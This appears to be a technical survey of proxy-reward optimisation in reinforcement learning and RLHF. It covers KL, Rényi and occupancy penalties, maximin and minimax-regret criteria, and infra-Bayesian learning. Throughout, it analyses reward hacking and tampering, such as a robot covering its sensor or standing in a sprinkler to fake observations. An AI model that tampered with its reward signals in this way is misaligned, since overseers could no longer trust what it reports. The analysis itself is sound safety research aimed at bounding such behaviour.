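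If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, relaxing the penalty can make the true return arbitrarily high. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and Kwa and colleagues give an example where the result fails without it. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a random error with standard deviation 2. An agent that selects answers with ever higher proxy rewards ends up choosing answers from this range, and the average true reward goes to zero.

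Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of divergence from the reference policy. But the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Other researchers have also found that true quality does fall when RLHF goes too far, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

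Later work has examined that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the agent selects higher proxy values, even though the correlation between goal and proxy tends to zero. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than the return to the reference level that Kwa and colleagues describe.

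Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π, π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π₀(a) · ( π(a) / π₀(a) )^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to actions that π takes far more often than π₀ does. In the example with the 1/x³ tail, the change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has an order-2 divergence of about 18. As α goes to infinity, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio π(a)/π₀(a), which a quantiliser caps.

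Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence from the reference policy keeps the proxy return finite for a broad class of tails, including heavy ones that fall like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi divergences of higher order kept the proxy closer to a more reliable reward than KL did. The theorem limits only the proxy return, so it doesn't rule out a bad policy whose proxy return is modest.

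### Tampering that lasts

A robot that tapes over its sensor receives the reward at every later step, but a KL penalty on actions applies only to the step when it puts the tape on. The discussion so far has not covered this case, because it treated tampering as an action that is rewarded once.

Suppose the reference policy applies the tape with a probability of one in a million per step, and γ is 0.99. A policy that applies the tape immediately and otherwise behaves like the reference policy incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats at the first step and nothing afterwards. The first step has a weight of 0.01, so the discounted penalty is only 0.14 nats. If β is 1, applying the tape is worthwhile if it raises the average observed reward by more than 0.14, even if no single reward is unusually high.

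The robust set has the same weakness. Once the tape is on, the observed reward is too high for every action. Whatever the value of β, the robust set contains no reward function that is lower than the observed reward for every action in a state.

A penalty on the occupancy measure depends on where a policy spends its time. The taping policy spends 99% of its discounted time with the sensor covered, compared with about 0.01% for the reference policy, so the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 9 nats instead of 0.14.

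Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true return, whereas a penalty on occupancy can. They also found this difference in a simulator where an agent doses insulin for diabetic patients and the proxy reward counts the cost of treatment. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves glucose far outside the healthy range. The true return was −72,600 under the reference policy and −599,000 without a penalty. The best action-level KL penalty gave −73,400, no improvement on the reference policy, and the best occupancy penalty gave −47,600.

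For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because there are no later states to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Proxies correlated with the true reward

Instead of using the robust set, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Designers can at least try to check this assumption, which Liu and colleagues later adopted. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, where a few automated cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is such a proxy under normal driving. Optimising it takes the agent away from normal driving. The automated cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

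Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

proxy return − λ · √χ²

where χ² measures the departure from the reference policy's occupancy measure, and λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A weaker correlation therefore calls for a stronger penalty. With m as the policy's rescaled proxy return, as before, they prove that

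improvement in true return ≥ (1/r) · ( m − √(1 − r²) · √χ² )

in units of the true reward's standard deviation.

ORPO does much better than KL on the single-step tampering example. Tampering is so rare under the reference policy that the correlation between observed and true reward is 0.991, which gives λ = 0.02. The best policy then almost always takes the better honest action and tampers 0.3% of the time. Its true return is 1.10, compared with 0.95 for the reference policy, and the bound guarantees nearly all of that improvement.

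But the designers would need to know r. Suppose they estimated it from 10,000 steps of the reference policy's behaviour. With 99% probability, the sample would contain no tampering, and the observed reward would match the true reward perfectly. They would then conclude that r is 1 and set λ to zero, and the agent would tamper all the time.

### The max-min version

ORPO optimises a bound that is not quite as high as it could be. Liu and colleagues instead find the exact worst case over all reward functions with correlation r, and train the policy against it. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the true reward must have the form

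R_true = r · R_proxy + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is unknown but uncorrelated with the proxy, and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy's return under the proxy is m, so only its return under Z is in doubt.

Let L(s, a) be the policy's share of time in a state and action divided by the reference policy's share. The policy's return under any reward function is the reference policy's average of L times that function. L has a variance of χ² under the reference policy, and its correlation with the proxy accounts for m² of this. The adversary can exploit only the remainder, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the return under Z is at least −√(χ² − m²). Multiplying this by √(1 − r²) and adding the return from the known part, r · m, gives the bound from the previous section, r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²), which is Theorem 1 in their paper and the objective that the agent maximises. In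 the worst case, Z is lowest where L most exceeds the value predicted from the proxy reward.

For example, suppose r is 0.6 and m is 2. If χ² is 5, the bound is 1.2 − 0.8 · 1 = 0.4, and the policy is certain to improve on the reference. If the policy earns the same proxy return with a χ² of 8, the bound is 1.2 − 0.8 · 2 = −0.4, and the policy may do worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.35 and −0.44 for the same two policies, so the gain in precision is modest.

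Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. Two are the traffic and insulin simulators. The third is a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the fourth is an RLHF task where a small reward model is the proxy for a large one. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Only this environment resembles tampering, because the sprinkler falsifies the robot's observations. The table gives each policy's true return and its estimated worst-case improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations.

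| Environment | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

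In all five environments, the max-min policy improved on the reference policy's true return and had a better worst case than ORPO, often by a huge factor. Part of that advantage comes from estimating L better. Both methods train a second network for this, but ORPO trains its network only briefly. With longer training of that network, ORPO's worst case in the tomato environment improved to −1.1, which is better than the max-min policy's.

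All the worst cases are negative, however, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference, and the gains in true return are only experimental findings. The reference policy has a worst-case improvement of 0, since its m and χ² are both zero, and the maximin policy must do at least as well. Training therefore did not find the maximin policy in any of the five environments.

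Liu and colleagues get positive worst cases with a variant of the method that also assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. With the proxy reward's features, its worst case was +0.20 in the traffic simulator and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When they evaluated the same policies with the true reward's features, some of which the agent had not seen in training, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

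The results also depend heavily on r. In the tomato environment, training with r set to 0.4 gave the true return of 8.24 in the table, but setting r to 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9 gave true returns below 0.4, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of behaviour with known true rewards and using the low end of the confidence interval. They also suggest minimising the largest regret over all values of r.

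### States the reference policy never visits

Theorem 1 gives no bound for a policy that spends any time where the reference policy never goes. In exact calculations this does no harm, because χ² is infinite for such a policy, so the agent avoids it. The KL penalty has the same effect because it is infinite for any action that the reference policy never takes, whatever the reward.

Trained agents do not calculate χ² exactly. ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in the traffic simulator, and about 0.025% in the tomato environment, in states and actions that Liu and colleagues could not find in the reference policy's behaviour. The max-min policy reduced this to zero in traffic and 0.001% with the tomatoes. The worst cases in the table leave out these visits. For the tomatoes, Liu and colleagues also give a corrected figure, which adds the share of time spent in these unseen states and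 actions multiplied by the lowest reward possible there, so even a very small share can matter if that reward is catastrophic.

They found no such visits in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but they suspect the estimating network may have failed to detect them.

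## What does a maximin policy do when the reward function is favourable?

All the guarantees so far are lower limits. They leave open how the agent behaves when the true reward function is more generous than the worst one in the uncertainty set, and the maximin criterion settles very little about that. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies and considers two reward functions possible:

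| Policy | Return under the adverse reward function | Return under the favourable reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 100 |

A and B are both maximin policies because each has a guaranteed value of 4, even though A is never worse than B and earns twice as much in the favourable case. C is not a maximin policy because its guaranteed value is only 3. Its return of 100 in the favourable case does not affect this, and neither would a larger return. An agent that maximised expected return would prefer C to A if the favourable reward function had a probability above 1/91, or about 1.1%.

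The tie between A and B is easy to break, but choosing C means giving up the maximin criterion, because C has a lower guaranteed value.

### Breaking ties

Planning software tends to return whichever maximin policy it finds first. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a robot crossing a slippery grid. The robot has two ways to move in each direction. One slips with a known probability, and the other with an uncertain probability that ranges from a lower value up to the known one. Both have the same worst case, but the uncertain move is never worse and may be better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the uncertain move in 85% to 90% of states when that move was listed first, but in only 21% to 23% when it was listed second.

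Abate and colleagues then ran the planner again, allowing only the tied actions and assuming the lowest probability of slipping. The resulting policy used the better move in every state, and the whole calculation took at most about twice as long.

Iancu and Trichakis (2014) give the general theory in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*. A solution is Pareto robustly optimal if it has the best possible worst case and no other solution dominates it. Policy A passes this test and policy B fails it. For a finite set of reward functions, the maximin policy with the highest total return across the set always passes, and so does the one with the highest weighted average return, if every weight is positive. The weights work like probabilities, but they are used only to break ties between maximin policies.

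Lexicographic maximin, or leximin, needs no weights. As Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, it compares policies by their worst case, then by their second-worst case if those are equal, and so on. A beats B because 10 is more than 5. But leximin needs a finite list of reward functions, and the list can affect the choice. Suppose policy D earns 4, 5 and 10 under three reward functions, and policy E earns 4, 8 and 5. From worst to best, the returns are 4, 5, 10 for D and 4, 5, 8 for E, so D wins. If the designers list the second reward function twice, the returns become 4, 5, 5, 10 for D and 4, 5, 8, 8 for E, so E wins.

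### After a good start

Ties can also arise in the middle of a task. Suppose a task lasts ten steps, with no discounting and no randomness. At each step the agent can work or idle. Idling gives no reward, and working gives the same reward every time, but the agent knows only that this reward is between 0.3 and 1. Always working guarantees a total reward of at least 3, and no policy can guarantee more.

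Another agent works until it has earned 3 and then idles. If each step of work earns 0.3, it works to the end. If each step earns 1, it stops after three steps with a total of 3, although it could have earned 10. This policy is also maximin, because it always earns at least 3. As long as rewards cannot be negative, a maximin policy can do anything in the remaining steps once the agent has earned the guaranteed value. The adversary would never choose a reward of 1 per step, so the criterion does not constrain what the agent does when it has 3 points after three steps.

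Randomness reduces this freedom because the guarantee is then about an average, and the agent may need its lucky runs to make up for unlucky ones.

Game theorists have long known about this gap. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, write that an equilibrium strategy offers "virtually no guarantees" about play in parts of the game that are reached with zero probability. The usual remedy is to assume that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, and let that probability shrink to zero. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists nine refinements of equilibrium that efficient algorithms can compute for two-player zero-sum games. One of them assumes that only the opponent makes mistakes, which suits a maximin policy because its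 adversary is imaginary.

If the adversary in the ten-step task occasionally chooses a high pay rate by mistake, the agent would lose some expected reward by idling after a good start, so it keeps working. The same mistakes break the tie between A and B, but they do not help C, because the probability of the favourable reward function eventually shrinks below 1/91.

The Pareto test also excludes the idling policy, since the policy of always working dominates it. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the test to two-stage problems, where some decisions can wait until the uncertain quantities are known. In its facility location example, solutions that passed the extended test did significantly better outside the worst case.

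### Solving again at every step

The agent could instead compute a new maximin policy at every step from what it now knows. After three steps at a rate of 1, it knows that the rate is 1, and the new policy earns another 7. Even if the rate could change from step to step, working would guarantee another 2.1. In a task without randomness, recomputing the policy never lowers the guaranteed total, because the old policy is still available and guarantees at least as much as before.

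In a problem with randomness, recomputing the maximin policy partway through can ruin its guarantee. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent has to bet $100 on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting on the signal guarantees an average gain of $98 in either environment. If the agent solves the problem again after seeing the signal, with both environments still in its uncertainty set, either bet could lose $100. The new maximin policy is therefore to toss a coin, and the guaranteed average falls from $98 to 0. The new calculation leaves out the signal's accuracy because an uncertainty set without probabilities can't represent it.

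Rectangular uncertainty sets avoid the conflict because the step-by-step method already plans for the worst case from every state, though this often makes the policy more cautious.

### Minimax regret

The agent needs a different criterion, such as minimax regret, to choose C. The best possible return is 4 under the adverse reward function and 100 under the favourable one, so the largest regret is 90 for A, 95 for B and 1 for C. C is therefore the minimax regret policy of the three. If the agent may randomise, it can reduce the largest regret slightly, to 0.99, by choosing A with probability 1/91 and C otherwise.

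For a finite list of reward functions and known transition probabilities, the linear programme for maximin needs only a small change. Let Vᵢ be the best return that any policy can achieve under Rᵢ. The agent then makes ρ as small as possible subject to

Σ μ(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ Vᵢ − ρ, for every Rᵢ in U

together with the flow constraints. This is the maximin problem after Vᵢ has come off each reward function, so that the best policy for each one scores 0. The problem becomes much harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best single policy is then NP-hard if the policy has to be deterministic and can depend only on the current state.

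They also consider designers who will learn shortly before deployment which environment is real, and who can prepare several policies in advance. In their benchmarks, preparing two policies instead of one always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the example here, preparing both A and C leaves no regret.

The maximin policy, A, is guaranteed a return of at least 4 under either reward function. A minimax regret policy is guaranteed a return within ρ of the best possible, so its lower limit is higher when the reward function is favourable. For C, the minimax regret policy, that limit is 3 in the adverse case and 99 in the favourable one.

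Minimising the largest regret can lead to a much lower worst-case return. If C returned −80 under the adverse reward function instead of 3, its largest regret would be 84, still less than A's 90. The agent would therefore still choose C, risking a return of −80 to do better in a favourable case that the designers may have thought very unlikely.

In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) call regret criteria "inherently optimistic". In their example, a planner chooses the site of a hub from an uncertain forecast of where customers will be. The site that minimised the maximum regret did worse than the site chosen by trusting the forecast, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case at every level of forecast error. They propose measuring how far a decision's worst case falls short of the best achievable worst case, and limiting this gap for uncertainty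 sets of every size at once. This would suit designers who do not know how wrong their proxy reward might be, but it brings back the focus on worst cases that excluded C.

### When one case forces a large regret

Since minimax regret is maximin on shifted reward functions, it has the same problem with ties. Suppose that in some environments the agent must open one of two doors, with a reward of 40 behind one of them and no clue which. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 20, and no policy can guarantee less. In other environments, which the agent can recognise at once, it can do a simple job worth 20. Its regret is 0 if it does the job and 20 if it doesn't, but the largest regret across all the environments is 20 either way, so an agent that never does the job still follows a minimax regret policy.

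Beukman and colleagues found that unsupervised environment design can leave an agent poorly trained on some environments. In this training method, an adversary keeps selecting the environments, called levels, where the agent's regret is highest. In one experiment, some levels were T-shaped mazes with a hidden goal, where the agent could not avoid a regret of 1.0. Ordinary mazes had a regret of at most 0.9, so the adversary almost never selected them, and the agent did not learn to solve them well.

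In another experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. In some levels it could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the reward or penalty. The adversary selected almost only guessing levels. After training, the agent guessed even when it could see the correct lever.

Beukman and colleagues solve a series of games. The agent first finds a minimax regret policy. It then sets aside the levels that the adversary used and fixes its behaviour in every history that could occur in them. Next, it minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels, changing only what it does in other histories. It repeats these steps until no levels are left. Beukman and colleagues prove that no round raises the largest regret over all levels or over the remaining levels. The agent in the betting example would keep trusting the signal, because its behaviour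 there is already fixed.

With this method, the agent pulled the correct lever whenever it could see which lever was correct. The method requires knowing which histories can occur in which levels and solving a new game each round. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that forced regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, and they designed their experiments to produce it.

### Regret and misgeneralised goals

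*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the criterion to agents that learn the wrong goal. For example, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and then ignore cheese anywhere else.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best expected return. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, training can stop with an agent that always goes to the corner. An agent whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum cannot make this mistake, provided it can see which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it stays within ε of the best expected return for any mixture of levels.

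In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the mouse the right goal only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. Methods that select levels with high regret succeeded at 1%. But these methods have to estimate regret, which depends on the best possible return. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of them used the highest return the agent had achieved so far as its estimate of the best possible return, and it did worse than ordinary training. With exact regret, the same method worked no matter how rare the informative levels were, as long as there were some. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, and proposes a better one.

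Maximin is less useful here because a single maze where the mouse cannot reach the cheese gives every policy a worst-case return of 0, just as the all-zero reward function does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent trained to maximise its worst-case return can still learn the wrong goal when even the best possible return on some levels is low. Their own result assumes a reliable reward signal for the true goal in the levels that matter, which rules out tampering.

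### Regret in language model training

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare maximin and minimax regret for RLHF. In their setup, an adversary can change a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a prompt, up to a limit on the total change. Suppose two answers score 1.1 and 0.8, and the limit is 1. The maximin policy chooses them equally often. The minimax regret policy chooses the better-scoring answer 65% of the time, because neglecting that answer could lose more reward than neglecting the other. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the minimax regret policy's true return is at least as high as the maximin policy's.

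In a test on a small language model, with a separate reward model judging quality, ordinary training improved the score by at most 1.27, worst-case training by 0.79 and regret-based training by 1.43. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the advantage over ordinary training depended on which version was used. The theorem also depends on the ranking being correct. If the answer that scores 1.1 does so only because of an error and its true reward is 0, the minimax regret policy chooses that bad answer more often than the maximin policy does.

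None of these repairs caps observed reward. The tie-breaking rules favour a policy with a higher return under some reward function, as long as it loses nothing under the others, and an agent using minimax regret will give up some guaranteed value for that higher return. If tampering raised C's observed return in the favourable case from 100 to 10,000, A's largest regret, calculated from observed returns, would grow from 90 to 9,990, giving the agent a stronger reason to choose C.

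## Can an agent that learns by worst-case reasoning handle unexpectedly good outcomes?

So far, the designers have supplied an uncertainty set, and the agent has planned for its worst member. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of agents that reason this way while they learn. The agent considers many possible laws. Each law describes some regularity in the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent plans as if an adversary controlled the rest. If a law is true, the agent should eventually do about as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing that law from the start. But this requirement hardly constrains the agent when things go better than any of its laws can explain, a gap similar to the one behind the ties between maximin policies.

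### Worlds too large to model

In standard learning theory, each of a learner's hypotheses fully describes an environment, giving a probability for every observation after every possible history. A good learner has low regret in every environment its hypotheses describe. The problem is realisable if the true environment is one of these, and non-realisable otherwise.

Outside games and simulations, an agent's hypotheses almost never include an exact description of its environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world is far too complex for an agent to compute with such a description. The world also contains the agent, and an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite. Other learners create a similar problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability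 of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may have to lie outside it, in which case the opponent faces a strategy it never considered.

Low regret in the environments an agent considers does not guarantee sensible behaviour in other environments. Suppose an agent can play X, which gives a loss of 0, or Y, which gives a loss of 1. After each action it sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on the loss. The agent considers only bandits, which are environments where the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the current action. One possible policy plays Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. In a bandit the pattern soon breaks. With γ at 0.99, the policy's regret is at most 0.02 in any bandit, and it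 tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so by the usual standard the policy has learned the whole class. But in an environment where the observations always follow the pattern, the policy plays Y forever and incurs a loss of 1 at every step.

Adding alternating environments to the list does not solve the problem, because the policy could instead play Y while the 1s fall exactly on the square-free numbers (those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). No environment with finitely many states is likely to produce that sequence for long, so a learner that covers every such environment can still fail in this way. Some real process might well produce the sequence because it follows a simple rule, whereas the agent would meet a particular random string only by bad luck.

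### Laws and the adversary

After each action, a law allows a closed, convex set of probability distributions over what comes next. An adversary called Murphy picks one of them at every step. Murphy knows the agent's policy and can choose less harmful distributions for a while so that the agent learns something false.

In the simplest laws, called infra-bandits, the set depends only on the current action. For example, a law might require that after action X the probability of observation 1 is between 17% and 31%, and that after action Y observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is very bad, the agent should choose X, because after Y the adversary could make observation 1 certain. The law would allow this because observations 2 and 3 would still be equally likely, each with probability zero.

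The theory usually counts losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If L is the total loss, discounted in the same way as the return, then the loss and regret of a policy π under a law Θ are

Loss(π, Θ) = max over ψ of E[ L | π, ψ ]

Regret(π, Θ) = Loss(π, Θ) − min over π′ of Loss(π′, Θ)

where ψ is any strategy that the law allows the adversary.

This regret uses a lower benchmark than minimax regret does. It compares the agent with the best result it could have guaranteed by knowing the law, rather than the best result available in the actual world. Suppose the law is that a slot machine pays at least 0.7 per round on average, and the machine actually pays 0.8. An agent that earns 0.7 per round elsewhere has no regret under this law. Appel and Kosoy use the lower benchmark because the higher one can be unattainable. In some robust MDPs, regret against the best choice in hindsight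 must grow exponentially with episode length.

### What the agent can learn

A class of laws is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that, under every law in the class, the regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, later rewards count for enough that the agent can explore for a long time with little regret.

Every class of infra-bandits is learnable. The proof uses a simple policy that plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often, but without ever stopping. Suppose the best action under the true law guarantees an expected loss of at most c. However the adversary plays, that action's average loss cannot stay above c once the agent has tried it many times. If another action's average rises above c, the agent switches away from it. The adversary can make a bad action look good only by giving the agent low losses,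 which count towards the agent's total. In the long run, the agent's average loss is therefore at most c.

Infra-POMDPs are a broader class. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent cannot see the state, only an observation that depends on it. An infra-POMDP allows a set of distributions for the next state. Kosoy proved that a class of infra-POMDPs is learnable if each has finitely many states and is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever the adversary does. Roughly speaking, a brief mistake then cannot do much harm, because the agent can always return to the state it was in.

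Without such a condition, learning may be impossible. Suppose one first action leads to permanent bliss and another to permanent misery, and the agent has no clue which is which. No policy has low regret in both possible environments. Infra-Bayesianism offers no solution to such traps. Other work uses pessimism to keep agents out of traps, but its proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy considers avoiding traps and learning without that assumption to be largely separate problems. Both approaches choose actions by maximin, so it may be possible to combine them.

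An agent with low regret under every law can also benefit from unexpectedly good outcomes, provided that one of its laws describes them. Appel and Kosoy observe that its average reward will come close to or exceed the highest value guaranteed by any law that the real environment obeys. Suppose the agent's laws are that a machine pays at least 0.1, at least 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. If the machine pays 0.65, the first six laws are true, and the agent must earn at least about 0.6 per round in the long run.

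### Why the agent does not expect the worst of everything

Worst-case reasoning may seem absurd as a general rule. In the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around that. Kosoy's answer is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior, a probability ζ(Θ) for each law, and minimises

Σ ζ(Θ) · Loss(π, Θ)

The worst case applies only within each law. One of the laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and if that law is true, the agent will learn it and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

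The prior also keeps the most extreme laws from making all actions look equally bad. Suppose 95% of it is on a law under which action A guarantees a reward of 0.7 and action B guarantees 0.4. The other 5% is on a law under which a meteor could destroy everything whatever the agent does, so both actions guarantee 0. The weighted values are 0.665 for A and 0.38 for B, so the agent chooses A. If it took the worst case over both laws, A and B would tie at 0, just as every policy tied when the uncertainty set contained the all-zero reward function.

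A law that predicts terrible outcomes still affects the agent's choices if the agent can make those outcomes less bad. For example, if a law gives the adversary more power when more energy is available, the agent has a reason to burn energy so that nothing hostile can use it. Whether it does so depends on how probable that law is and how much the agent would lose by wasting the energy if the world were normal.

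An agent can also lose its guarantee when it learns from observations. In the earlier example of a $100 bet, this happened because the agent solved the maximin problem again after it saw the signal. The update rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. For each environment, the agent tracks how probable the observation was and how much the observations that did not occur would have added to its average.

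Suppose the agent planned to bet on the signal, and the signal points to the first environment. There, this signal had a probability of 0.99, and the opposite signal would have added −$1 to the average. In the second environment this signal had a probability of 0.01, and the opposite one would have added $99. The agent compares its options as follows:

| Choice | Total in the first environment | Total in the second environment |
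|---|---|---|
| Bet on the signal | 0.99 · 100 − 1 = 98 | 0.01 · (−100) + 99 = 98 |
| Toss a coin | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 99 = 99 |

Betting on the signal has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

### Good luck that no law explains

Now suppose the observations in the X and Y example affect the loss. Each 1 adds 10 to the loss and each 0 adds nothing, while playing Y still adds 1 more than playing X. Each of the agent's laws is an infra-bandit that restricts the probability of a 1 to some range, which is the same for both actions. The policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate still has low regret under every law.

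If a law caps the probability of a 1 at 99% or less, the pattern cannot last, because it needs a 1 at every second step. The policy soon settles on X. If the law allows a higher probability, the adversary could keep the pattern going for a long time, but it would gain nothing. The agent loses an average of 6 per step under the pattern, 5 from the 1s and 1 from playing Y, but would lose at least 9.9 if the adversary showed a 1 as often as the law allows. The adversary would never show so many 0s, so what the agent does after seeing them has no effect on its worst-case loss. If the real world happens to alternate, the agent goes on playing Y for ever.

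Richer laws can prevent such failures, which is an advantage of infra-Bayesianism over a list of complete environments. No finite-state environment produces the square-free sequence, but a simple law captures much of it by setting the observation to 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and letting the adversary choose the rest. The adversary then controls two-thirds of the steps, so an agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 per step on average.

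By contrast, a policy could play Y as long as the observations match the square-free sequence. The adversary can produce this sequence, and because about 61% of whole numbers are square-free, the agent then loses an average of 6.08 per step from the 1s and another 1 for playing Y, or 7.08 in total. The policy's regret under the law is therefore 0.41, so a learner with low regret cannot behave this way.

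The agent needs a law that explains enough of the 0s that the remaining 0s could be concessions the adversary might make to trick it. It can have such a law without recognising the square-free numbers. A law about the multiples of 4 alone would be too weak, because the adversary could then make the agent lose 7.5 per step without any tricks.

A story about a hot stove shows how odd the resulting behaviour can be. An agent has learned that touching the stove always burns its hand, but it has no laws about the rest of the world. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it would expect from an adversary. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. Together, the sunshine and the coin are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so no adversary would have given it both just to get it burned.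 None of its laws accounts for this much luck, and touching the stove would no longer add to its worst-case regret.

The regret bound does not require the agent to touch the stove. A natural learning algorithm would pick a law that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it. It would therefore leave the stove alone unless touching it was optimal under some plausible law. But a law can have several optimal policies. Suppose observation p gives a loss of 0 and observation q a loss of 1, action a adds no loss and action b adds 0.1, and the agent knows nothing about what determines the observations. Always playing a is optimal. Playing b after each p and a otherwise is also optimal, because the adversary never shows p.

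A stricter rule could require the agent to do its best even after observations that the adversary would never choose. With no further knowledge, the agent then could not play b. Under a more specific law, however, playing b after a p might cause the next p, so the stricter rule would allow it. An agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to conclude that touching the stove is simply bad, since it might always do some good elsewhere. Any learner has to explore and will sometimes burn its hand, but it is stranger that an unrelated good outcome, such as good weather, should cancel a guarantee about stoves.

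### Why a cap on average loss does not help

An obvious fix is to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per step", with many different values of c. A run of good luck would then be evidence for a law with a low c, and the agent would keep avoiding the stove.

It is hard to specify what period the average should cover. For example, a law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 steps. But if runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, they will eventually break every law with a fixed period, and the agent will again have no explanation.

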